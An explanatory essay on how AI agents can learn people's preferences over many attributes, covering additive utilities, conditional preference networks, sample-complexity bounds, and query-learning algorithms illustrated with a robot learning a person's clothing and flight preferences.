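# Learning preferences over many attributes from examples, for AI agents that act on what people want

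## Why an agent needs a compact model of preferences

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants, by asking questions or observing their behavior, so that someone else can choose on their behalf. Human analysts and software that recommends products have done this for decades. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now need to do it too whenever they book, buy or allocate something for a user. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. The traveller also cared about the length of the journey but left it out of the instruction.

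The agent in this story did what the traveller told it to do. In Ellis and Huang's view, the problem is that people cannot fully put their preferences into words. The traveller could add "no long layovers", but tickets also differ in departure time, baggage allowance, refund terms and many other ways, and a list of wishes doesn't specify how much the traveller would pay to save an hour in transit. An agent could instead infer the preferences from examples. In an experiment with choices between lotteries, an agent that used thirteen of a person's past choices predicted 74% of that person's later choices, while an agent that used the person's written instructions predicted 71%.

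### How much people hand over

In late 2026, people ask AI about purchases far more often than they let it buy things for them. Visa (2026), the payments company, reported that 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant and 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) gives the sample as 2,065 people and adds that 61% would trust Visa to manage an agent's payments, though Visa has a commercial interest in that finding. Agents already have ways to pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a "Wallet," launched by OpenAI in November, that lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets. Yet AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

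*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy that day, while agents placed about one order in 6,150. The first figure seems at odds with a Bank of America survey from earlier in the season, which found that 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% in 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*). But the bank asked only about intentions and has no data on whether shoppers are using AI less.

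Travel looks similar. On Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, people use the built-in assistant well before they order, and 42% of their requests concern attractions, according to *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), which uses data on 31 million users. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Across nine areas of life, 15.0% of the answers were "the entire amount", compared with 21.1% for travel. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the figures measure attitudes rather than behaviour. Many respondents wanted the agent to do much of the work and leave the final approval to them.

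Asking the person to approve a purchase makes a wrong one less likely, but the agent still needs to know what the person prefers. If it shows a traveller five flights out of several hundred, it has already rejected the rest without the traveller seeing them.

### Counting the options

An *attribute* is a feature on which options differ, such as price or number of stops. An *outcome* is one complete option, with a value for every attribute, and a *combinatorial domain* is the set of all outcomes that the attributes can form. Each yes/no attribute doubles the number of outcomes, so if flights differ on twenty of them, such as whether the flight is nonstop or refundable, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. Real domains are often larger, because attributes like price take many values. For this reason, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) say in *CP-nets* that it is usually infeasible to assess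 a person's preferences over outcomes directly.

A million outcomes form about 550 billion pairs (1,048,576 × 1,048,575 ÷ 2). An agent wouldn't have to ask about every pair, since a person who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. But N outcomes can be ranked in N! different orders (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), and no yes/no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders still possible. A method that always recovers the full ranking therefore needs at least log₂(N!) answers in the worst case, or about 19.5 million here. At ten seconds an answer and eight hours a day, the traveller would need about eighteen and a half years to give them.

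Finding only the best outcome takes fewer comparisons, but it still takes 1,048,575, because every outcome except the winner has to lose at least once. That is far too many, and if the winning flight has sold out, the agent still knows little about what to buy instead.

Structure in the preferences makes the agent's problem manageable. An attribute is *preferentially independent* of the others if the person's preference between its values stays the same whatever values the other attributes take. For example, if seat type is preferentially independent, a traveller who prefers an aisle seat on a cheap morning flight also prefers one on an expensive night flight. When every attribute is independent in this way, the agent can learn the preferred value of each by asking about one *swap*, a pair of outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute, so twenty attributes take twenty questions.

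However, twenty answers don't determine most of the ranking. They settle a pair only when one outcome is at least as good as the other on every attribute, which is true of 3²⁰ − 2²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, of the 550 billion pairs, some 0.6%. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two attributes. If a person prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, then a₁b₁ is the best outcome and a₂b₂ the worst, but we can't tell whether the person prefers a₁b₂ or a₂b₁. Asking about more single-attribute swaps won't help, because under independence the answers to all 10,485,760 swaps in the domain repeat the same twenty facts. To learn how a person trades one attribute against another, an agent needs comparisons in which at least two attributes differ, or some other evidence about trade-offs.

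An *additive utility* stores those trade-offs. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the person likes better, and an additive one is a sum of separate contributions from the attributes:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Here xᵢ is 1 if the outcome has attribute i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. If nonstop weighs 5, refundable 3 and morning departure 1, a nonstop flight with neither of the other features scores 5 and beats a refundable morning flight with a stop, which scores 4. Twenty numbers now rank a million outcomes. (An agent that buys the cheapest flight regardless is acting on a model in which only price has a weight.)

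The weights also reduce the number of answers the agent needs. Attributes on which two outcomes agree cancel out of the comparison, so the 550 billion pairs contain only about 1.7 billion different questions. Each question divides the possible sets of weights in two along a flat surface, and a standard bound on the number of pieces such cuts can make gives at most about 2⁵²⁸ different rankings. Counting therefore no longer rules out finding the whole ranking with about 530 well-chosen answers, compared with the 19.5 million needed without the weights.

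### What the additive model gives up

An additive model is compact, but it cannot represent a preference that depends on another attribute. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. In an additive utility, the soup's contribution cancels when the diner compares two wines with the same soup. The fish-soup preference then requires white to weigh more than red, and the vegetable-soup preference requires the opposite, so no weights satisfy both. An agent that uses additive weights will serve this diner the wrong wine with one of the soups, however many examples it collects.

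The designer can repair this by adding a weight for each combination that matters, such as "fish soup with white wine". Twenty yes/no attributes form 190 pairs, so a model that allows every pair to interact has 210 weights, and one that also allows every three to interact has 1,350. A model with every possible interaction has 1,048,575 weights and is no longer compact. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, instead records which value of each attribute the person prefers, all else equal, given the values of the few attributes that this preference depends on. It fits the diner exactly, but it has no weights, so it leaves many trade-offs undecided.

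Besides the independence of single attributes, additivity requires that trade-offs between attributes stay the same when other attributes change. A traveller who accepts a stop in return for a refundable ticket on a morning flight must accept the same exchange on a night flight, and many travellers wouldn't.

### What an agent can learn from

The simplest kind of example is a *pairwise comparison*, a statement that a person prefers one outcome to another. A choice from a menu contains several comparisons. Someone who picks one flight out of ten has ranked it above the other nine, but the agent doesn't learn how they rank those nine. Corrections are also comparisons. If the agent proposes a booking and the traveller changes only the departure time, the proposal and the corrected version form a swap, since they differ in one attribute.

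Statements in words cover more cases but are easier to misread. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant that a round table was better than a square one that was otherwise much the same, not that any round table was better than any square one. Philosophers call the first reading *ceteris paribus*, "all else being equal". The difference is enormous when there are many attributes. With twenty yes/no attributes, an all-else-equal statement about one of them settles which option is better in 524,288 pairs. Without that qualification, it settles about 275 billion, half of all the pairs there are. The agent that bought the flight with the layover had read "cheapest" without the qualification.

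Most of these examples carry *ordinal* information, which shows which outcome a person likes better. *Cardinal* information shows how much better. Suppose one traveller gives three flights utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the flights in the same order. But if the agent can choose either the middle flight for certain or a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst, it should take the middle flight for the first traveller and the gamble for the second, because the gamble has an expected utility of 5 for both. Comparisons between sure outcomes don't directly distinguish the two travellers, so an agent has to ask about gambles or amounts of money, or assume a form of utility in which trade-offs between attributes reveal the sizes of the differences in utility.

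What an agent can learn from examples also depends on who picks them. In *passive learning* the learner is given the examples, such as a record of past bookings, while in *active learning* it chooses its questions. Suppose a traveller will accept a layover up to some limit, between zero and sixteen hours, to save $200 on a fare. An agent that always asks about the middle of the remaining range can find the limit to within fifteen minutes in six questions. An agent that reads old bookings can find it that precisely only if some of the trips happen to fall near the limit, and there may be none. But reading old bookings takes none of the traveller's time, and they record decisions made with real money, whereas answers to questions are often about hypothetical choices.

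### How many examples, and how much computing

A learner can't expect certainty from a handful of examples, so the usual standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. With high probability, say 95%, the learner must produce a model that errs on only a small share of new cases, say 5%. The new cases must come from the same source as the examples. That condition is easy to break, since a record of business trips may be a poor guide to a family holiday.

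In a finite class of H models, one of which is right, a model is bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. The chance that a bad model agrees with m random examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that any bad model agrees with all of them is at most H(1 − ε)ᵐ. This falls below δ once m reaches (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε. With ε and δ both at 5%, about 7,400 random comparisons are enough for the 2⁵²⁸ additive rankings. For rankings with no structure, the formula gives 270 million.

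Counting models is a crude way to measure a class, and it fails when there are infinitely many. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that a class can label in every possible way. If a class can fit any answers to a set of examples, fitting it to them gives no basis for predicting the next answer. Given twenty swaps, one for each attribute, the additive class can reproduce any pattern of answers with some choice of positive and negative weights. Its VC dimension is therefore at least twenty, and a standard result on linear models shows that it is exactly twenty. For unstructured rankings it is 1,048,575. The number of examples that a good learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε, which suggests hundreds of comparisons rather than thousands for the additive model, although the theory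 does not determine the constant factors precisely.

Hundreds of examples is still far too many to ask of someone buying a plane ticket. The calculation also assumes that people answer consistently, which they don't; with inconsistent answers, the number of examples needed for the guarantee can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. So a practical system has to manage with fewer examples, by choosing which questions to ask, starting from what other people prefer, or stopping as soon as it knows enough for the decision at hand.

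Even with enough examples, the computer must still find a model that fits them. For additive weights and consistent answers, a standard method called linear programming finds suitable weights quickly. When some answers conflict, finding the weights that agree with as many answers as possible is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. No one has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

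When a preference-learning problem is NP-hard, no known method solves it both quickly and exactly on every input as the number of attributes grows. The definition of NP-hard doesn't require exponential time, and nobody has proved that all NP-hard problems need it. Small cases may be manageable, and approximate answers are often good enough.

### From decision analysis to a general proposal

Methods for modeling preferences over many attributes are older than AI agents. Multiattribute utility theory, whose standard reference is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book, establishes which kinds of independence between attributes justify which forms of utility function, so that an analyst can interview a decision maker one attribute at a time. From the early 1970s, marketing researchers developed conjoint analysis, in which people rate or choose between whole products described by their attributes,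 and researchers infer the value of each feature from the answers. AI researchers then tried to automate the interview. Boutilier and colleagues had in mind recommender systems, product configuration and medical decisions, where users may lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply a detailed utility function. The user of a shopping agent is in much the same position, except that the agent may also complete the purchase.

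This history led to a proposal meant to work in any domain. Designers describe the options by their attributes and choose a class of compact models, which are descriptions of preferences far shorter than a list of all outcomes. The class might be additive utilities, CP-nets, or lexicographic preference trees, which compare outcomes on the most important attribute first and move to the next only on a tie. The designers then learn one model from a small number of examples and let the agent act on it. The arithmetic doesn't depend on flights, so if the proposal is sound, it should work as well for clothes, flats or university courses.

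A compact model rests on assumptions that can't be checked by arithmetic alone. Someone has to list the attributes, because a learner with no attribute for layovers can't learn that the traveller hates them. The class of models has to suit the person; additive weights, for instance, don't suit the diner with the two soups. The person also has to have preferences for the agent to find. In explaining why shopping is hard for AI, Visa says that consumers often don't clearly know what they want at the outset, and may know that they want a television but not yet which specifications they need.

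## A robot that learns clothing preferences by asking questions

A CP-net can represent the preferences of the diner with the two soups, but an agent first has to find out that the choice of wine depends on the soup. A thousand attributes have 999,000 possible dependencies, and the agent doesn't know in advance which are real. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, worked out how to find them with very few questions. Their main example is a domestic robot that lays out evening clothes for its fictional owner, Susan, who is always late from work and has to change in a hurry. The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no trial with real users, so its numbers hold for a person who behaves as the theory requires.

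### Susan's preferences as a network

The wardrobe has six attributes with two values each, which gives 64 outfits. The coat is a trench coat or a parka, the hat is large or small, the jacket and the trousers are each black or white, the shirt is red or white, and the shoes are heels or flats. Susan cares about only the jacket, trousers and shirt, which come from an earlier version of the example by Boutilier and colleagues. She prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. If the jacket and trousers are the same colour, she prefers a red shirt, because the outfit needs some colour. If they differ, she prefers a white shirt, because a red one would be too flashy.

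A CP-net represents these preferences as a graph with a table for each attribute that matters. An arrow from the jacket to the shirt means that Susan's preference between shirts depends on which jacket she is wearing, and the jacket is then a *parent* of the shirt. Each table has one rule for every combination of the parents' values:

| Attribute | Parents | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | none | black over white |
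| Trousers | none | black over white |
| Shirt | jacket, trousers | both black: red over white |
| | | both white: red over white |
| | | black jacket, white trousers: white over red |
| | | white jacket, black trousers: white over red |

Koriche and Zanuttini measure the size of a network by adding its rules and its arrows, so this one, with 6 rules and 2 arrows, has size 8. The coat, the hat and the shoes have no rules and don't appear in it.

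Every rule holds all else equal, so the jacket rule applies to all 32 pairs of outfits that differ only in the jacket. Suppose Susan is wearing a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. If she changes to the black jacket, the colours no longer match and the red shirt becomes the wrong one, but under the jacket rule she still likes the new outfit better. Boutilier and colleagues point out that in every CP-net, going against a preference about a parent is worse than going against a preference about an attribute that depends on it. This priority follows from the direction of the arrows, even though Susan never stated it.

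### Comparing two outfits

The robot can chain the rules together to compare outfits that differ in several attributes. Suppose Susan is wearing black trousers, a white jacket and a red shirt. The jacket and trousers don't match, so changing the red shirt for a white one is an improvement. Changing the white jacket for a black one is another. With black trousers, Susan therefore prefers the black jacket and white shirt to the white jacket and red shirt. A chain like this, in which each step changes one attribute for the better, is an *improving sequence*. One outcome *dominates* another if an improving sequence leads from the second to the first.

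The jacket, trousers and shirt make eight possible outfits, which form 28 pairs. The rules determine which outfit is preferred in 24 of them. In each of the other four, one outfit has a black jacket with white trousers and the other has a white jacket with black trousers. No improving sequence connects them, because it would have to replace a black garment with a white one, and the network has no weights to show whether the jacket matters more to Susan than the trousers.

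The network has no rules for coat, hat or shoes, and no improving sequence can change an attribute that has no rules. The network therefore doesn't rank even the best outfit with flats above the worst outfit with heels. The 64 outfits form 2,016 pairs, and the network ranks only 192 of them. Koriche and Zanuttini distinguish a missing preference, which leaves two values incomparable, from indifference, which makes them equally good. A sensible robot would act as if the shoes made no difference, but that assumption isn't part of the model.

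The robot can find the best outfit in one pass through the network, as long as the network is *acyclic*, meaning that its arrows never form a loop. It starts with the attributes that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and works down the arrows. Here it picks the black jacket, the black trousers and then the red shirt. If the black trousers are in the wash, it sets the trousers to white and picks the best shirt for that combination.

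If two outcomes form a swap, the robot only has to look up one rule. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder, because the search for an improving sequence can run into dead ends. Suppose the robot has to determine whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt dominate a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. They do, because Susan can improve the second outfit by changing the jacket and then the shirt. But she could also improve it by putting on black trousers, and no later improvement would bring back the white ones. Boutilier and colleagues showed that the comparison is NP-hard for acyclic networks in general, though it is fast when each attribute has at most one parent.

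This model suits a wardrobe better than a shop. Any clean jacket goes with any clean trousers, so the robot can build the best outfit one garment at a time. An airline sells only particular flights, and may not offer the best combination of attributes. The agent then has to compare the available flights, and the network may leave many pairs unranked. Boutilier and colleagues give a quick method for sorting options so that the order never contradicts an acyclic network. The order within an unranked pair is arbitrary, though.

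### Corrections and questions

The robot starts with the list of six attributes but no information about which ones matter. Koriche and Zanuttini let it ask two kinds of question, both from a theory of learning that the computer scientist Dana Angluin set out in 1988. In a *membership query*, the robot asks whether the person prefers one outcome to another. "No" can mean that they prefer the second outcome or have no preference between the two. In an *equivalence query*, the robot proposes a complete model of the person's preferences and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a pair of outcomes that the model gets wrong.

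No one could look over a preference network and confirm that it is correct, so Koriche and Zanuttini replace the equivalence query with something Susan might do. The robot lays out the best available outfit according to its current model. If Susan doesn't like it, she changes one item and goes out. The outfit she rejected and the one she wore form a swap, which serves as the counterexample. The next morning, when she has more time, the robot may ask her a few membership queries. It needs these queries because Koriche and Zanuttini proved that corrections alone are not enough to learn acyclic networks efficiently.

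### How the robot finds a dependency

The robot stores each rule it learns along with the outfit it learned the rule from. Suppose it has learned so far that Susan prefers the black jacket.

On the evening of the first ceremony, the white trousers are in the wash. The robot lays out the black jacket and the black trousers. It has no rule for shirts, so it picks the white one arbitrarily, and Susan swaps it for the red one. The robot adds the rule "red over white", with no conditions, and stores the outfit.

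Before the second ceremony, the black trousers are in the wash, so the robot lays out the white trousers with the black jacket and, following its new rule, the red shirt. Susan swaps the red shirt for the white one, which contradicts the rule. Some difference between the two evenings must have reversed her preference, and it could be any of the other garments.

The robot finds it by mixing the two outfits. It takes the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the trousers and shoes from the second, and asks whether Susan would prefer the red shirt to the white one with this outfit. She says no, as she would have on the second evening. The robot then switches to the first evening's trousers and asks again, and she says yes. Only the trousers changed between the two questions, so her preference between shirts must depend on them. The robot replaces its shirt rule with two: red over white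 with black trousers, and white over red with white trousers.

This is a *binary search*, in which each question roughly halves the number of attributes that could be responsible. The robot runs the same search if a rule turns out too broad because Susan has no preference in some of the cases it covers.

Koriche and Zanuttini end the example here, before the robot has discovered that the jacket influences the choice of shirt. If the black jacket were in the wash one evening, the robot would lay out the white jacket, black trousers and red shirt. Susan would change to the white shirt, and the robot would trace the change to the jacket by asking three questions. It could then use its stored outfits to add the jacket's colour to its earlier shirt rules without asking about them again. Two more corrections, one for the trousers and one for the shirt that goes with an all-white suit, would complete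 the network. In total, the robot would have needed five questions and six corrections, including the one that taught it about jackets.

### How many questions it takes

In general, for a network of size |N| with e arrows among n attributes, the robot needs at most |N| + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each counterexample gives the robot at least one rule or arrow it was missing, and the robot never adds an arrow that isn't in Susan's true network. So there are at most |N| counterexamples, and one last equivalence query confirms the result. Each search finds one new arrow and takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries.

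For Susan's clothes, that makes 9 equivalence queries and 2 × 3 = 6 membership queries. If the robot described each outfit by a thousand attributes and Susan still cared about the same three, it would still need 9 equivalence queries, but 2 × 10 = 20 membership queries. With a million attributes, it would need 40 membership queries. Learning theorists call such an algorithm *attribute-efficient* because the number of queries depends mainly on how complicated the preferences are, and only logarithmically on how many attributes the designer listed. This is useful in online shopping, where a product may have thousands of recorded attributes and a customer cares about a handful. Koriche and Zanuttini also used the VC dimension of CP-nets to show that no algorithm could do much better.

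The bound is less impressive when one preference depends on many attributes, because each of those attributes doubles the number of rules. Suppose Susan wants a red shirt only if ten other garments are all black. She can say this in one sentence, but the table for the shirt has 1,024 rules, and the robot may need a separate correction for each. Koriche and Zanuttini considered shorter tables that merge rules. They showed that if some preferences may be missing, learning such tables is at least as hard as a machine learning problem that had been open for many years.

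### When a choice changes several things at once

Susan's corrections are unusually informative because she changes one garment at a time. Choosing from a list rarely involves options that differ in only one way. In a second example from Koriche and Zanuttini, the robot lists flights to a conference for Susan in an order that fits its current model. If she books a flight further down, she must prefer it to the one at the top, but the two may differ in several ways.

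Susan's preferences about flights form a chain. She would rather leave one day before the conference than two. If she leaves one day before, she prefers a day flight so that she can rest at the hotel. If she leaves two days before, she prefers a night flight. She wants business class on a night flight and economy on a day flight. The robot knows only which day she prefers to leave. It ranks a night flight in economy first, but she books a day flight in business class.

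The robot can't tell from this whether the time or the class determined Susan's choice, so it investigates both. It starts with the class, and asks about business and economy on two flights that are opposite in every other attribute. It asks each question in both directions, in case she has no preference, which makes four questions. Her answers differ between the two flights, so the class must have a parent, and three more questions identify it as the departure time. Seven questions about the departure time then show that her preference about it depends on the day, which brings the total to fourteen questions from one booking.

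This method works only if no attribute has more than one parent, so it would fail on the shirt, which has two. For v relevant attributes, it needs at most v + 1 equivalence queries and 4v + e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries. In Susan's full flight network, which also has a preference for direct flights at night, v is 4 and e is 3, so the limits are 5 and 25.

### Why the robot asks about one attribute at a time

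All the robot's questions are swaps, even when Susan's choices are not. Koriche and Zanuttini give two reasons. Citing the marketing researchers Paul Green and V. Srinivasan, they say that people can compare options meaningfully only if the options differ in very few attributes. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, give the example of someone choosing between two laptops, each with a good feature that the other lacks. The choice is much easier if the laptops are identical except for one feature. Koriche and Zanuttini's second reason is that swaps are easy for the computer, which needs to look up only one rule to compare the answer with its model. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles add that using only swaps loses no information, because a person's answers to all possible swaps determine the CP-net completely.

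Health researchers have faced the same problem in *discrete choice experiments*, surveys in which patients choose between treatments described by their attributes. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* covered fourteen attributes but showed only four in each question. It cites earlier research in which people dropped out less often and answered more consistently when the options shared some values. In *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment*, each question showed five of eight attributes and held the other three equal.

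These surveys still vary several attributes at once, because swaps alone wouldn't show how much nausea a patient would accept for a lower risk of stroke. A CP-net doesn't represent such trade-offs, so its learner needs only swaps.

Simplifying a question can also change the answer. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* reports a survey about the burden of a chronic lung disease, with fifteen attributes grouped into domains. In versions where the attributes in a domain could have different levels, instead of all sharing one, respondents found the choices harder but also gave that domain more weight. Attention may affect answers about swaps in a similar way. If the robot asks Susan only about the shirt, she may express a preference that would never have influenced a real decision.

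Swaps are also harder to answer than they look, because the answer may depend on the attributes that the two options share. The robot's search relies on this dependence. When it asks about red and white shirts for the second time, only the trousers have changed, so Susan has to notice them to give the right answer. With six garments, she probably will. With a thousand attributes, she would have to take in 999 shared values, and the robot could change hundreds of them between questions. Each question counts once toward the bound of 20, however long it takes to read.

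### Learning without corrections

Alanazi and colleagues doubt that equivalence queries have a realistic counterpart when the user is a person. In the only practical uses they know of, a program gives the answer, for example by checking a guess about how another program behaves. They accept that a system could treat each wrong prediction as a counterexample. But a recommender tries to predict the best product, whereas an equivalence query tests the model's predictions about every pair of products.

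Susan's corrections answer part of this objection, since she judges an outfit and never sees the network. But they test the network much less thoroughly than a true equivalence query would. If all her clothes were always clean, the robot would soon lay out the black jacket, black trousers and red shirt every time. She would have no reason to change anything, even if the robot's rules for every other combination were wrong. The robot learns about the other combinations only because garments are sometimes in the wash. Similarly, an agent that buys things can learn about other preferences when products sell out.

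Alanazi and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that use only membership queries. If each attribute has at most one parent and the person has a preference in every swap, the agent can detect whether an attribute has a parent by asking two questions. It asks about the same swap in two contexts that differ in every other attribute. If the attribute has a parent, the parent's value changes, so the answer changes too. A binary search then finds the parent. The whole method takes at most about 2n + e log₂ n questions, or twice as many if some preferences may be missing. For the hardest networks of this kind, even a teacher who already knew the person's preferences would need 2n examples to convey them, so the method can't ask many more questions than necessary.

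Susan prefers a red shirt both with a black jacket and black trousers and with a white jacket and white trousers. If the robot asked only about these two opposite contexts, it would wrongly conclude that the shirt has no parents. To allow for two parents, it needs a set of contexts in which every pair of other attributes takes all four combinations of values. Six contexts are enough when there are six attributes, and fourteen when there are a thousand. The designer also has to set a limit on the number of parents in advance, which Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm doesn't require.

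The robot has to do this for every attribute, including those Susan doesn't care about, and ask in both directions because some preferences are missing. That makes 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 questions for the original wardrobe and 1,000 × 14 × 2 = 28,000 for the one with a thousand attributes, not counting any searches for parents. With corrections, the limit was 20.

If the robot can only ask about swaps, no choice of questions would restore the logarithmic dependence on n. Alanazi and colleagues consider a person with no preferences at all. Such a person would never correct the robot, so a single equivalence query is enough. With only swap questions, the robot has to go through every attribute to discover that none matters. Corrections make a thousand attributes manageable because they direct the robot's questions to something Susan has shown she cares about.

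### Wrong answers and missing answers

Up to this point Susan has answered every question correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also study people who say "I don't know" to some questions, and people who answer some of them wrongly because they misunderstand or are annoyed. They assume that a person who hears the same question again will give the same answer, so repeating it doesn't help. (Errors that vary at random need other methods.)

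Their remedy is to ask about the same swap in slightly different contexts. Suppose there are twenty attributes, none with more than two parents, and the agent wants to check whether Susan prefers the red shirt in a particular outfit. It changes one of the other nineteen attributes at a time and asks about the shirts again. At most two of these changes involve a parent of the shirt, so at least seventeen of the nineteen true answers match the true answer for the original outfit, and the agent goes with the majority. Under the conditions Alanazi and colleagues give, this works even if Susan leaves fourteen of the nineteen questions unanswered, or gets six of them wrong.

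Wrong answers require far more extra questions than missing ones. The agent knows which questions Susan skipped and needs extra questions only for those, but it has to check every answer to find the wrong ones. With twenty attributes and up to two parents each, the basic method takes at least 160 questions even if Susan has a preference in every swap. Checking every answer raises that to more than 3,000.

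The majority vote also requires errors to be spread out. The rule about shirts with a white jacket and white trousers covers only eight swaps in the original wardrobe. If Susan can't answer any of the eight, no algorithm can learn the rule from questions about swaps. This seems quite likely, because someone who has never worn an all-white suit will be unsure about all eight for the same reason. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents an algorithm that tolerates contradictory answers while looking for the attributes that others depend on, and reports tests on synthetic and real data.

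### What the robot takes for granted

The robot can't discover an attribute that isn't on its list. Suppose Susan wears white shirts to formal dinners and red ones to parties, and the robot has no attribute for the occasion. After a party she teaches it "red over white", and at a later dinner she changes the red shirt for the white one. The next morning, with the dinner still in mind, she answers "no" every time the robot asks whether red would have been better. After three questions the search arrives at the shoes, because they are last on the list and the procedure can't end without finding a parent. The robot now has a false dependency and a longer table, and Susan's choice at the next party will contradict it again. A single careless correction can have the same effect.

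The guarantee also requires the network to be acyclic, and many preferences about matching clothes are cyclic. Koriche and Zanuttini give the example of someone who wants her jacket and trousers to contrast. With a black jacket she prefers white trousers, with white trousers she prefers a black jacket, and the same holds with the colours reversed. These preferences are consistent, but her preference for each garment depends on the other, so no acyclic CP-net can represent them and the proofs behind the algorithm do not apply. Susan's preferences are acyclic only because she wants a black jacket whatever shirt she is wearing. If she disliked flashy outfits enough to prefer a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, her choice of jacket would depend on the shirt as well.

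Boutilier and colleagues defend acyclic networks because they found such networks natural in their own work on web pages and medical documents, and had difficulty constructing cyclic examples that made intuitive sense. A designer can also avoid a cycle by combining attributes that depend on each other, for example by treating jacket and trousers as one attribute, "suit", with four values. That makes the tables larger, and the designer has to know about the mutual dependence before the robot has learned anything.

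Recording the person as indifferent can also cause problems. Someone may not mind whether their jacket is black or white as long as the shirt matches it. But in a CP-net, indifference between jackets means indifference whatever the shirt. Combining this with a rule that the shirt should match the jacket produces a contradiction, as Boutilier and colleagues show with a two-attribute example.

Attributes with more than two values require more questions. If Susan had ten shirts of different colours, the robot would have to rank them each time it added a rule, which Koriche and Zanuttini estimate would take up to about 33 comparisons. She may also have no preference between a blue shirt and a green one, or never consider some colours for a ceremony. Koriche and Zanuttini left open whether an algorithm can learn such partial rankings without the number of questions growing quickly with the number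 of colours.

Finally, the robot treats every outfit that Susan accepts as evidence that its model is right. But she is in a hurry, and Koriche and Zanuttini acknowledge that she can't inspect every aspect of the robot's choice. If she overlooks the wrong shirt, the robot will lay it out again in the same circumstances. The bound limits how many corrections Susan has to make, but not how many evenings pass before she makes them. For example, the rule for the all-white suit can come up only when the black jacket and the black trousers are both in the wash, and until then neither Susan nor the robot can know that it is missing.

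## Learning the same preferences from past choices alone

Susan's robot needed few questions because it could ask about any pair of outfits, but many agents can't ask. A program that reads someone's old bookings has only those bookings to learn from, and a robot whose owner won't answer questions has only her corrections. Koriche and Zanuttini treat both situations as learning from equivalence queries alone. A program with a file of past choices finds counterexamples by searching the file for choices its current model gets wrong, while a program that watches someone live gets a counterexample each time it makes a wrong prediction.

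Such a learner can fail because the examples carry too little information, because the class of models is too rich for the number of examples, or because finding a model that fits takes too much computing. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Ten garments among a thousand

Suppose the wardrobe has 1,024 items, each available in two colours, and one of them is the shirt. Susan wants a red shirt if ten particular items are all black, and a white shirt otherwise. She prefers each of the ten in black and doesn't care about the other 1,013. The robot knows all this except which ten items they are. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten items from the 1,023 that aren't the shirt, so that many networks could be the right one.

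Koriche and Zanuttini's proof assumes that Susan is as unhelpful as possible. Her corrections are always true, but she picks the ones from which the robot learns least. If the robot proposes a network that never favours a red shirt, she points to an all-black outfit and says she wants red with it. All the candidates give the same answer for that outfit, so the robot can't rule out any of them.

If the network does have a rule that favours red, we assume the rule mentions at most twenty items, because a table with twenty parents already has 1,048,576 rules. Susan picks an outfit that fits the rule and has exactly twenty black items besides the shirt. The robot's network favours red, but she says she wants white. Her answer rules out only the candidates whose ten items are all among those twenty. There are 184,756 such candidates, less than one in 10¹⁸ of the total.

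At that rate the robot would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ corrections. If it could also ask questions, it would need at most 1,045 corrections and 100 questions with the method from the previous section. Questions help because the robot can ask about outfits that this Susan would never mention. If everything is black except the hat, her choice of shirt shows whether the hat is one of the ten.

In general, with n attributes, log₂ n hidden parents and proposed networks of size up to nᵏ, one correction rules out at most a fraction (k log₂ n ÷ (n − 1))^(log₂ n) of the possibilities. As n grows, this fraction shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n, so the number of corrections needed outgrows every such power. Angluin, who invented the technique, called such uninformative counterexamples *approximate fingerprints*. Every correction in the argument is a swap, so simpler comparisons wouldn't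 help the robot.

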